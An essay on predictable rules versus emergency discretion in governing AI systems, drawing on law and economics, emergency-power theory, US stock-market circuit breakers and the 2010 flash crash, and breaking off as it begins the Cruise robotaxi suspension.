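# Predictable rules and emergency discretion in governing AI systems

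## Rules, discretion and emergency powers

AI governance consists of the laws, company policies and official decisions that determine who may build, use and switch off artificial intelligence systems. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that develop them publish safety frameworks, which are policies that specify the safeguards required for models with dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Governments have passed laws too, including the European Union's AI Act. Whoever writes such a policy or law has to decide how much to settle in advance. A company can announce that it will stop training a model if a certain test result appears, or it can wait for the result and decide then. A regulator has the same choice about ordering a product off the market.

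The choice between predictable rules and discretion is much older than AI. Lawyers have debated it as rules versus standards, and economists as rules versus discretion. Constitutional scholars have asked what a government may do in an emergency that its laws did not foresee.

A rule is a norm whose author fixes its content before a case arises. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a requirement that frontier AI developers evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. A standard is a norm that gets its content when somebody applies it, such as a duty to keep frontier systems "safe and secure". Discretion is the freedom of an official or a company to choose among several permitted decisions. A head of safety has discretion if she may respond to a worrying test by releasing the model, delaying it or offering it to only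 a few customers. An emergency power is authority to act before the usual procedure is complete, as when a regulator may order a model offline today and hear the developer's case next week. A trigger is a finding or event that permits or requires a measure, and an if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated trigger occurs.

*Rules vs. Discretion*, an explainer from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, distinguishes rules that require the same conduct in all circumstances from rules that prescribe different responses to different circumstances. "Switch the model off after any security breach" is a rule of the first kind. "Cut its internet access after a minor breach and switch it off after a major one" is also a rule, of the second kind, provided that its author has defined "minor" and "major" beforehand.

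### What a rule costs, and when the cost pays

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow gave the choice between rules and standards its usual economic form. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) observed that rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to work out their content beforehand. Standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply, because each person who wonders what the law requires, and each official who judges past conduct, has to do part of the work that a rule-maker would have done once.

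If a rule costs W more to write than a standard but saves s each time somebody applies it, the rule is cheaper once the number of cases exceeds W/s. For example, if the rule costs 80 more to write and saves 8 per case, the two break even at 10 cases.

Two refinements matter for AI. First, a "case" is any occasion when someone needs to know what the norm requires, so a developer that checks a planned release against the rule adds to the count even if no dispute follows. Kaplow also argued that people who can cheaply find out what the law requires are more likely to comply. Second, a rule's total savings depend on how long it lasts. If three cases arise each year and technical change makes the rule obsolete after two years, it applies to six cases and saves 48, less than the 80 it needs to recover. If it lasts four years, it applies to twelve cases and saves 96, which is more than enough.

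A rule can be worth writing for an emergency, even though this arithmetic generally favors standards for rare events. A ready rule saves more per case in an emergency because it also avoids the harm that continues while people decide what the norm requires. If it saves 400 instead of 8, the break-even point falls from 10 cases to 0.2, and the rule is worth writing if its author expects at least one chance in five of needing it once.

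This holds only if the rule is right, and a rule for an event without precedent may well be wrong. It is hard to specify today which behaviour of a future model will be dangerous. But a legislature or a company can easily settle in advance who may order a shutdown, whom that person must call and after how many days the order lapses, because these provisions hardly depend on the details of the danger.

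### Promises that are best to make and hard to keep

Besides cost, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found a reason to prefer rules even when a decision-maker is well informed and well meaning. In their example, society would be better off if nobody built houses on a flood plain, and a government might announce that it will never pay for dams to protect houses there. Once the houses stand, however, the dams are worth building. People foresee this, so they build, and the government then builds the dams. Kydland and Prescott concluded that choosing the best action at each moment does not produce the best result overall, because people act today on what they expect the policymaker to do tomorrow. Economists use the term time inconsistency for this problem, in which the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to follow when the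 time comes.

The two-period version of their model shows where the loss comes from. Let S be the welfare that the policymaker wants to maximise, π₂ the policy of the second period, and x₁ and x₂ what people do in the first and second periods. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how that conduct depends on policy. A policymaker with discretion, choosing in the second period, sets π₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

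The best plan, chosen at the outset, satisfies a longer condition:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The additional term is the effect of expected policy on people's earlier decisions, x₁. By the second period, people have already made those decisions, so a policymaker choosing then has no reason to count that effect.

A promised pause in AI training has the same structure. Suppose a developer promises to stop training for six months if its model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Rivals who believe the promise postpone their own riskiest projects, which raises the developer's payoff by 10. Pausing once the model reaches that level lowers the payoff by 4.

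| | Developer pauses | Developer carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals believed the promise and held back | 6 | 10 |
| Rivals did not believe it | −4 | 0 |

By the time the developer has to keep its promise to pause, its rivals have already made their choice, and in either row it does better by 4 if it carries on. Rivals who can work this out do not believe the promise, so the developer ends with 0, although a promise it could not break would have brought 6. A penalty of more than 4 for breaking the promise changes the outcome. With a penalty of 5, carrying on yields 5 in the upper row and −5 in the lower, so pausing is better in both and the rivals have reason to trust the promise. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a promise to pause and later dropped it.

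The table counts only the developer's own gains, but the result does not depend on selfishness. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to their Nobel prize, stresses that the problem arises even when government and citizens want the same thing and no unexpected shock occurs. It also traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to this research. Economists concluded that if one body finds a promise hard to keep, institutions have to be designed to secure the commitment. For an AI developer, this could mean leaving the decision about when to resume training to someone who gains nothing from an early restart.

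The argument applies only where people adjust their earlier conduct to the policy they expect, which is why Kydland and Prescott contrasted economic planning with a game against nature. An emergency in which a model fails in a way nobody imagined resembles nature, because the failure does not depend on what anyone expected the regulator to do. The model's developer did have expectations, however. If developers expect regulators never to switch off a model that hospitals depend on, they have a reason to make hospitals depend on theirs, and perhaps to spend less on safeguards. People similarly have more reason to build houses on a flood plain if they expect the government to protect them from floods.

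Not every broken promise shows time inconsistency. A company that abandons a pause may have learned that the danger was smaller than it feared, or it may have given in to the temptation in the right-hand column, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Kydland and Prescott's framework allows for new information, because a policy fixed in advance can specify different actions for different observable events. A company could apply this to a pause by writing down at the start which findings would end it.

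Kydland and Prescott favoured simple rules, so that everyone would notice when a policymaker departed from them. They suggested making the rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. They proposed, as one possibility, that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. The exception for emergencies is sensible but awkward, because someone has to decide what counts as an emergency, and that person may be the policymaker the rule was meant to constrain.

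### How sure one must be before acting

Evidence of danger is rarely conclusive when a decision has to be made. For example, a developer who sees a model behave oddly in a test has to judge whether the test is flawed or the behavior is the start of something serious. Elementary decision theory gives a threshold for acting.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning a shutdown that turns out to have been unnecessary, and M the cost of a miss, meaning a real danger that nobody stopped. Waiting has an expected cost of pM. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Acting is better when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

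p > F/(F + M).

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, a decision-maker should act whenever the probability of danger is above 1%.

The threshold for a shutdown depends only on how many times worse a miss would be than a false alarm, and people disagree about that ratio. Suppose two officials read the same test report and agree that the probability of danger is 3%. One believes a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold is 1% and she orders the shutdown. The other believes it would be 9 times as bad, so his threshold is 10% and he waits. More testing will lead them to the same decision only if it moves the probability below 1% or above 10%. They disagree about how bad the worst outcome would be and, more fundamentally, about how much weight a remote catastrophe deserves against a certain inconvenience.

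A written probability trigger settles in advance how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, whether or not its drafters notice. A rule to act at probability t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm, which is 9 times for a 10% trigger and 99 times for a 1% trigger. A standard such as "act on an unreasonable risk" postpones the argument over that ratio until the emergency, when there is least time for it.

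The formula assumes that acting removes the danger completely. If a shutdown would prevent only half the harm, because copies of the model are already in circulation, the threshold roughly doubles, from 1% to 1/(1 + 49.5), or about 2%. Stability, in the sense of continuity of service, also affects the threshold, because false alarms do more harm as more people rely on a system. If the harm from a needless interruption grows from 1 to 11 while the harm from a miss stays at 99, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. Regulators may therefore have good reason to be more hesitant with a widely used model than with an obscure one, though a widely used model may also do more damage, which raises M and lowers the threshold.

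If the threshold for emergency action is a 1% probability of danger, officials who act just above it will find that the danger was not real about 99 times in 100, even though each decision was correct. Reviewers therefore have to ask what the evidence supported at the time. If they ask only whether the danger was real, most of these decisions will look like mistakes, and officials who expect to be judged that way will wait too long to act.

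### What makes a decision checkable

A reviewer can check a decision against a rule with little more than the rule's text and the facts. For example, if a company has promised to pause when a model completes more than half of a fixed set of tasks, an outsider can check compliance using the model's score. A promise to pause when risk is unreasonable is harder to check, because the outsider needs the company's reasoning and something to compare it with.

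The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out what such checking depends on. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he described eight ways in which a king fails to make law and derived a requirement from each. Laws should be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradictions, possible to obey and reasonably constant over time, and officials should follow the laws they have announced. The last requirement is especially important for safety frameworks. If a developer publishes a threshold and quietly raises it when a model gets close, people can no longer use the published text to predict what the developer will do.

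Fuller's requirements suit rules best. For decisions that rules cannot settle, the administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis proposed in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that officials confine discretion by setting its outer limits, structure it by guiding choices within those limits, and accept checks on it from superiors, courts or others. His tools for structuring discretion included open policy statements, findings, reasons and precedents. If an official publishes her reasons for one shutdown, others can compare it with the next, and she will have to explain why she treated a similar case differently. Checking decisions for consistency makes even a vague standard partly checkable, but only once there are several decisions to compare.

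Poudyal (2026), in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, roughly measures how often institutions meet this demand. He defined structured discretion as a named authority applying stated criteria through a usable procedure, with a route to review. He then tested the public documents of five Western Australian universities against 15 scenarios, ranging from AI help with drafting to an AI system representing a student in an appeal. Of the 75 combinations, the documents gave a definite answer in 6, structured discretion in 14, and no determinate answer in 55. Usable paths became rarer as the AI systems gained independence. The documents provided one in 16 of the 25 cases in which a person stayed in control, 4 of the 25 in which a person delegated a task, and none of the 25 in which the system acted on its own.

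In all 50 cases where authority was the problem, the documents named someone responsible, but only in general terms and without sufficient criteria or process. Poudyal coded every case alone and studied documents rather than conduct, so his figures may understate how well staff cope in practice. Anyone drafting an emergency plan can still learn from the pattern, because "the safety team will decide" is the kind of provision he found inadequate.

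Accountability is a decision-maker's duty to explain a decision to a person or body, called a forum, that can impose consequences. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) divides it into three powers of the forum: to request information, to discuss it with the person responsible, and to sanction that person. He finds all three in clause 61 of Magna Carta, which let any four of 25 elected barons bring a complaint to the king and allowed the use of force if the king offered no redress. Kun writes about holding AI systems and their makers to account, but the same three powers can also be used to test whether the people who switch AI systems off are accountable.

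The most important weakness of rules is their reliance on proxies. Rule-makers care about danger, but nobody can measure it directly, so rules refer to something measurable instead. The EU AI Act uses the amount of computation that went into training, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. As Schuett and colleagues point out, computation is only a proxy for capability, and capability is only a proxy for risk. Both proxies can be wrong. Better training methods can produce the same capability with less computation, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold while a harmless one stays above it. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock named this problem after the difficulty AI researchers have in specifying an objective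 that captures what they want. Using the threshold as a first filter, followed by a proper risk assessment, limits the damage for models above the threshold but doesn't help with dangerous models below it.

Rules can also leave gaps. A duty to test a model before release does not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, however capable it is. Developers can game a rule by stopping a training run just short of a threshold or by preparing a model for the specific test the rule prescribes. Standards are harder to game because nobody knows in advance exactly what will count, but this makes them harder for honest developers to follow.

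### Four views of emergency power

Gaps in the rules and failed proxies are most dangerous when someone must act immediately. Constitutional scholars, writing mostly about war, terrorism and civil unrest, disagree about what should take over when the ordinary rules do not fit. Their main disagreement is over whether lawmakers can write useful rules in advance for an event they cannot describe.

Bruce Ackerman thinks the law can constrain emergency powers by regulating their duration and the consent they require, rather than the emergency itself. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he proposed that a president may declare an emergency alone, but only for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature can then extend it for two months. Each further two-month extension needs a larger majority, first 60%, then 70%, then 80%, so a smaller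 and smaller minority can end the emergency by withholding its votes. The president can act quickly at the beginning, when speed matters, but the power has a sunset, a date on which it lapses unless renewed, and each renewal is harder to obtain. Bills to let officials shut down AI models are similar insofar as they write the power into law beforehand.

Oren Gross doubted that law can limit emergency powers without making them part of ordinary law. Statutes written for a crisis tend to outlast it, and courts that stretch the constitution to approve an urgent measure leave a precedent for the next government. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003) he suggested that officials who find it necessary to break the law should do so openly, admit it and submit to the public's judgment. The public may ratify the act, for instance through a pardon or an immunity law, or may let prosecution and damages take their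 course. Either way, the law that was broken stays as it was. Uncertainty about the public's verdict should make officials hesitate before they decide that they must break the law.

A company would follow Gross's pattern if it cut off a model in breach of its contracts, published its reasons and accepted the lawsuits. The main weakness of his proposal is that it relies on officials to disclose their own violations, and those with the worst reasons for acting have the strongest motive to stay silent. A frightened public may also forgive too readily.

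Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, argued in *Political Theology* (1922) that every legal norm presupposes a normal situation. The law therefore cannot specify in advance which facts constitute an exception or which measures will end it, and the sovereign is whoever decides that an exception has arrived. On this view, Ackerman's timetable binds only a ruler who consents to it.

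Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reach a conclusion that sounds similar to Schmitt's, but they argue from the capacities of institutions. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and a later book, *The Executive Unbound*, they argue that legislatures are slow and courts lack information, so both defer to the executive in a crisis and are right to do so. This argument is open to evidence in a way that Schmitt's claim about the nature of law is not. Posner and Vermeule also think that elections and public opinion restrain the executive, and that a president who wants to be believed has reason to bind himself, for example by appointing members of the other party or an independent commission. Binding oneself in this way is also the remedy for time inconsistency, though Posner and Vermeule arrive at it while arguing for discretion rather than for rules.

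Their premise that power should go to whoever has speed and information also applies to AI, but in an AI emergency that may often be the developer rather than the government. The developer holds the logs and the off switch, and it also has the most to lose from using them. Ackerman's scheme has a similar problem. Legislators can vote within two weeks, but unless they can obtain and understand the evidence, their vote adds little beyond delay. A workable arrangement for AI would have to get information to the reviewer as well as set a deadline for the review.

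### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues proposed a sequence for regulating frontier AI in ordinary times. Lawmakers should begin mostly with high-level principles (their term for standards), such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties should closely monitor how developers comply, with access to information and the power to correct them, and governments should build expertise quickly. The requirements should become more specific as good practice emerges. Some could be rules from the beginning, such as the categories of information that developers must report about their models.

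The proposal rests on seven stated assumptions:

- Frontier AI risks change quickly, and nobody understands them well.
- Many safety practices are still immature.
- Developers are in the best position to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
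- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Most of these assumptions fit Kaplow's comparison of costs. Changing risks and immature practices raise the cost of writing a good rule and shorten its life. With only a handful of large developers, there are few cases, and rich companies can afford the lawyers that a vague duty requires. The exception is the assumption about incentives. Schuett and colleagues concede that it could support either side, because companies that put profit first may exploit the freedom a principle leaves them, or may follow the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose. Time inconsistency supports rules for at least one kind of duty, the costly promise that falls due later, because a vague promise is the easiest to reinterpret when it falls due.

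Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if adequate safety measures existed and lawmakers could describe them, if others could innovate on safety as well as developers do, or if legal certainty were a main aim. In 2024 they thought these conditions did not hold. US nuclear regulation began with concrete rules written by in-house experts and later moved towards a more principle-based approach, so regulation does not always move from principles to rules.

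None of the seven assumptions addresses how quickly a regulator must act. A regulator can work from a principle when it has months to assess a developer's safety measures, but if it has only an hour, it must first interpret the principle under pressure, perhaps against the developer's objections. One can favour principles for developers' everyday duties and fixed rules for emergency procedure, and the cost comparison above supports that combination.

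### Seven questions for each case

Comparing a stock exchange, a transport regulator, a data protection authority and an AI company requires asking the same questions about each, and seven such questions follow from the arguments above.

1. What triggers action? The trigger may be a number, a finding or somebody's sense of alarm, and it implies a view of how costly a miss would be.
2. Who decides? It matters whether that person gains or loses by acting, and whether anyone else can act if he does not.
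3. On what evidence? The decision-maker may have measured the danger itself or a proxy for it, and may depend on the regulated company for the data.
4. How fast? Some measures take effect within seconds and others after weeks of hearings.
5. With what reasons? Published reasons let others test a decision and compare it with the next.
6. With what review? A court, a board or the public may be able to question the decision, correct it and impose consequences, before the measure takes effect or afterwards.
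7. How does the measure end? It may lapse on a fixed date, end when someone meets stated conditions, or last until the person who imposed it has a change of mind.

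## Trading halts in automated stock markets

Stock exchanges have decades of experience with numerical triggers, and they now apply them to markets in which software places most orders. In response to the crash of October 1987, US exchanges introduced circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after prices fall by a set amount. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, had lost almost 23% in a single session, still the record according to Kiplinger's *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?*. Jefferies' *When the Market Moves the Market* (2023) puts the share of trading that followed rules or algorithms at 30% in 2006, more than 60% in 2008 and more than 80% in the early 2010s.

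Most of these programs are conventional algorithms that carry out instructions people wrote, such as selling a block of shares in small lots through the afternoon. Some firms also use machine learning, but the history of trading halts is mainly evidence about fixed triggers on fast automated systems, and only indirectly about AI.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, partly because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes the findings of investigators from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where Berman was an adviser, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The program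 had no limits on price or time, so it sold faster than buyers came forward. Standing orders to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts that morning to about 1,000 by about 2:45 p.m.

The fall spread from futures to shares. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that the Dow lost more than 5% in the five minutes to 2:47 p.m. It then stood 9.16% below the previous day's close, and it recovered most of the sudden drop in a minute and a half. Procter & Gamble fell much further, by about 37%, and a few shares traded for a penny. The penny prices came from stub quotes, which dealers posted at absurd prices only to meet a formal duty to quote. Schapiro thought people would probably have stopped such trades, whereas the programs followed their code regardless of the outcome.

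No circuit breaker halted the stock market. The first trigger was a 10% fall in the Dow, and even that caused no halt after 2:30 p.m. under the schedule set out in the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011). The halt lengths partly reflected how long the New York Stock Exchange had once needed to reopen.

The rule had also become outdated before an earlier crash, on 27 October 1997. Its triggers were then falls of 350 and 550 points in the Dow, rather than percentages. The Dow had risen so much since the late 1980s that a fall of only about 7% reached the 550-point trigger and closed the market for the day. The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998.

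Exchange rules allowed officials to cancel "clearly erroneous" trades. After the close on 6 May, they applied this to trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in 326 securities. Schapiro (2010) acknowledged in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* that the 60% threshold was "set after the fact". An investor who had sold Procter & Gamble shares at their lowest price had to bear the loss, because the price had fallen only 37%.

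### Why an unknown cut-off drives buyers away

The cancellations also affected people who had bought during the crash. Suppose a share trades at $40 at 2:40 p.m., and a few minutes later a dealer buys one at $15 and resells it at $20. If both trades stand, she makes $5. But with a 60% cut-off, officials cancel trades at $16 or less, which voids her purchase but not her sale. She must now deliver a share she does not own, and once the price has recovered, buying one for $40 leaves her with a $20 loss.

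Let q be the probability that officials cancel only the purchase, and assume that otherwise both trades stand. Her expected gain is 5(1 − q) − 20q, which is negative once q exceeds 20%. A dealer who knows the cut-off can avoid this risk by bidding slightly more than $16, but one who doesn't may stop bidding, which leaves fewer buyers when they are needed.

The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee concluded that unclear rules on cancelling trades had added to traders' uncertainty, and it called for rules fixed in advance. Berman's evidence points mainly to other causes. In interviews lasting several hours each over the summer of 2010, traders told SEC staff that they had withdrawn because prices were moving too fast, they had reached their own risk limits, or they could not tell whether their data were correct. Uncertainty about cancellations therefore probably made the crash worse, but rules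 on cancellation alone would not have prevented it.

The futures exchange had settled more of its response in advance. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), its software paused trading if a chain of automatic sales was about to push the E-mini's price outside a preset "no bust" range of six points in either direction. Trading paused for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., and the price then rebounded. CME Group (2010), which ran the exchange, testified that it had cancelled no trades. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee doubted that five seconds would be enough if prices were falling because of genuine bad news.

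### Price bands and market-wide halts

In June 2010 stock exchanges began to pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. The pause gave people time to check for errors and place new orders, but it came after the damaging trade. One mistaken order could trigger it, and trading then stopped for the full five minutes even if buyers returned at once. In September the SEC approved fixed price cut-offs for cancelling trades and gave exchange officials less discretion to depart from them. For events affecting 20 or more securities, the cut-off became 30% from the reference price. New rules in November banned stub quotes, which are placeholder quotes set far from the market price.

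Price bands, which the SEC approved on 31 May 2012, prevent the damaging trade itself. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* introduced them to investors under their official name, Limit Up-Limit Down. For a falling share, they work as follows:

1. A computer continually works out the share's average price over the previous five minutes.
2. For most large companies, it sets a band from 5% below that average to 5% above it. Smaller companies and very cheap shares have wider bands.
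3. Exchanges refuse to carry out trades outside the band.
4. If sellers are waiting at the bottom of the band and buyers do not take up their offers within 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes and then reopens with an auction.

If the average is $100, for example, nobody can sell the share below $95. The band moves with the average, so a share can still lose half its value over an afternoon, but not in one trade.

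The SEC also approved new market-wide halts on the same day, based on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from its previous close. A fall of 7% (Level 1) or 13% (Level 2) stops all trading in US shares for 15 minutes. Each of these levels can cause only one halt a day, and neither applies at or after 3:25 p.m. because the market normally closes at 4:00. A fall of 20% (Level 3) at any time of the trading day closes the market for the rest of that day.

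Suppose the index closed at 5,000 yesterday and falls through all three levels today.

| Time | Index | Fall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:50 a.m. | 4,650 | 7% | Trading halts until 10:05 |
| 10:40 a.m. | 4,640 | 7.2% | Trading continues, because the Level 1 halt has already happened |
| 11:30 a.m. | 4,350 | 13% | Trading halts until 11:45 |
| 2:10 p.m. | 4,000 | 20% | Trading ends for the day |

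If the index first reached 4,650 at 3:26 p.m., trading would continue unless it went on to reach 4,000.

These rules would have halted trading on 6 May 2010. Slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) prepared for a public meeting that month put the S&P 500's fall at 8.58% between 2:45 and 2:47 p.m., past the Level 1 threshold. The halt would have come when many individual shares were just beginning their worst falls, and it would have delayed the market's recovery, which took only minutes.

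### Three tests of the triggers

The price bands were under the most strain on 24 August 2015, when worries about the Chinese economy led to heavy selling around the world. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reported that the most heavily traded fund tracking the S&P 500 had fallen more than 5% before US markets opened. The bands then caused 1,278 trading halts. The halts affected 327 exchange-traded products, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and can be traded like a single share. The S&P 500 never fell the 7% needed to trigger a market-wide halt.

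Safeguards that delayed trading in individual shares seem to have triggered trading halts in funds. Dealers value a fund from the prices of the shares it holds. The New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards kept nearly half of those shares from trading when it opened, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Without those prices, dealers could not value the funds, and fund prices fell until the bands stopped trading. Delayed openings in New York cannot explain everything, because the price of a fund that holds only Nasdaq-listed shares also swung sharply. Compliance Week (2016) reported that inconsistent responses by the exchanges made the problems worse, and that the exchanges later worked to align their procedures.

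China's first market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell through both levels, reaching the second about seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it fell through both again, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but acknowledged that some investors had hurried to trade as the index neared a threshold, which added to the fall. He also acknowledged that the rule's harmful effects had outweighed its benefits.

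The American market-wide halts performed better in March 2020, as investors reacted to the coronavirus pandemic. *Wall Street circuit breakers* (Morris, 2020) describes how the S&P 500 fell 7% in less than five minutes of trading on 9 March. The resulting halt was the first market-wide one since 1997, according to Kiplinger, and three more followed on 12, 16 and 18 March. On the first three of these four days, the index closed lower than when trading stopped, and on 16 March it closed down 12%. But it never fell 13% in a day, and the market avoided the absurd prices of 2010.

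A working group of exchanges and trading firms later judged that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, and the SEC made the rules permanent in 2022. The group's finding warrants some caution, because the exchanges were assessing their own system and nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without it.

### The magnet effect

A known threshold can speed up selling as the price approaches it. Investors who expect trading to stop have a reason to sell while they still can, and their sales bring the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled it in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), long before the Chinese experiment.

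Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, showed how it can arise even among investors who plan carefully. Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about the market's prospects.

1. Optimists borrow from pessimists in order to hold more shares than they could otherwise afford.
2. While the market is open, optimists can sell some shares whenever prices fall and so keep their debts under control. During a halt they cannot, and bad news could ruin them. They therefore need to repay their loans before trading stops.
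3. Optimists without loans can hold fewer shares, so pessimists must hold more. The price has to fall to a level that pessimists will accept.
4. As the price nears the threshold, a halt becomes more likely and the price moves towards that lower level. Bad news then has a larger effect than it would in a market without a circuit breaker, which makes a halt more likely still.

In the basic model, trading does not resume after the halt, so the halt is more like China's 7% threshold or the American 20% level than a 15-minute pause. The model implies that circuit breakers do harm when people trade mainly to share risks, but can do good when people trade mainly on mistaken beliefs.

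The evidence from real markets is mixed. Chen and his co-authors found support for their predictions in market data. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz (2004) studied the New York Stock Exchange on 27 October 1997 and found that traders hurried to complete their trades before the second halt. David Cho and colleagues (2003) studied Taiwan, where shares could move at most 7% a day. They found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower one. The upper-limit result is useful because panic selling cannot explain why prices would accelerate upwards.

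By contrast, David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish stock exchange, where a share that reaches its limit goes into a short auction. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath (2019) studied the pauses introduced in the United States after May 2010. They found that traders changed their behavior in anticipation of a pause, and that the pauses helped the market find a new price. But volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose afterwards, so the pauses did not calm the market as their designers had hoped.

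These findings are compatible if the effect depends on how long people expect to be unable to trade. Spanish traders faced a wait of minutes. In China, a further fall of two percentage points after the first halt was enough to close the market until the next day, whereas in the United States a further fall of six points triggers another 15-minute halt. The comparison is not conclusive, because selling also accelerates in crashes that have no threshold, but it suggests that the spacing of thresholds and the length of halts matter as much as whether a threshold exists.

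### What regulators can still decide

Price triggers do not cover every emergency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US stock exchanges stayed closed until 17 September, although no index had fallen far enough to trigger a halt. Congress has also given the SEC emergency powers, including the power to change trading rules temporarily. The seven questions from the introduction show how much an emergency order differs from an automatic halt.

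| Question | Market-wide halt | SEC emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% | The SEC finds that an emergency exists |
| Who decides? | Nobody, once the rule is in force | The SEC's commissioners |
| On what evidence? | The index and the time of day | Whatever information the commissioners have |
| How fast? | At once | As soon as the commissioners agree |
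| With what reasons? | The published rule | A published order |
| With what review? | The SEC reviews the rule, not each halt | A federal court of appeals, on the information available to the SEC at the time |
| How does it end? | After 15 minutes, or at the next day's opening | After ten business days, or up to 30 calendar days with an extension |

The SEC used this power in September 2008 to ban short selling, a way of profiting from falling prices, in nearly 800 financial companies. The ban had an expiry date and lasted only about three weeks, which limited any harm it did. At the end of that year the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said that its costs appeared to have outweighed its benefits and that the commission would not do it again.

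The price bands and market-wide halts apply regardless of what software placed an order, so a trading agent built on a language model faces the same limits as a program from the 1990s. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund recommended that authorities consider new circuit breakers, and new rules on the deposits traders must post, in case AI-driven trading causes sudden crashes. US regulators do not appear to have changed the trading halts for that reason in 2025 or 2026.

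### From share prices to AI capabilities

A trading halt is less disruptive than most measures against a dangerous AI model. Investors lose little when trading stops for fifteen minutes, so exchanges can accept many false alarms. A developer that stops training for six months loses much more, and a hospital that loses a model it relies on may have no substitute.

Market-wide halts also apply to every exchange at once. On 6 May 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many shares under its own rules while other exchanges kept trading. Investigators and some market participants disagreed about how much harm this did, but Berman compared the lack of coordination to a stadium in which half the spectators stand and half sit. An AI developer that pauses alone is in a similar position to the New York Stock Exchange that day, because its customers can switch to a rival.

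The magnet effect may also have a counterpart in AI governance. A developer that expects a test result to delay its next release has a reason to release the model before running the test. Exchanges do not have this problem because traders cannot postpone the calculation of the S&P 500.

That difference in measurement is the main reason to be cautious about the comparison. Exchanges calculate the index throughout the day from trades that everyone can see. Developers learn about a dangerous capability only by testing for it, which can take days or weeks, and the result depends on the tools testers give the model and how hard they try to draw out the capability. A model may also become more capable between tests because somebody connects it to new software. Even if a safety framework defines a capability threshold as precisely as a 7% fall, the developer may not know which day the model crossed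 it.

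## California's suspension of Cruise's driverless taxis

In October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Cruise, a robotaxi company about 79% owned by General Motors (GM), to take its driverless cars off the state's roads. Three weeks earlier, Cruise had given the DMV an incomplete account of a serious accident. Regulators depend heavily on what companies report, because no public index measures how dangerous a driverless taxi is. The DMV needed no new law to act, because its regulations already allowed it to suspend permits immediately. Ackerman favors this kind of advance provision for emergencies.

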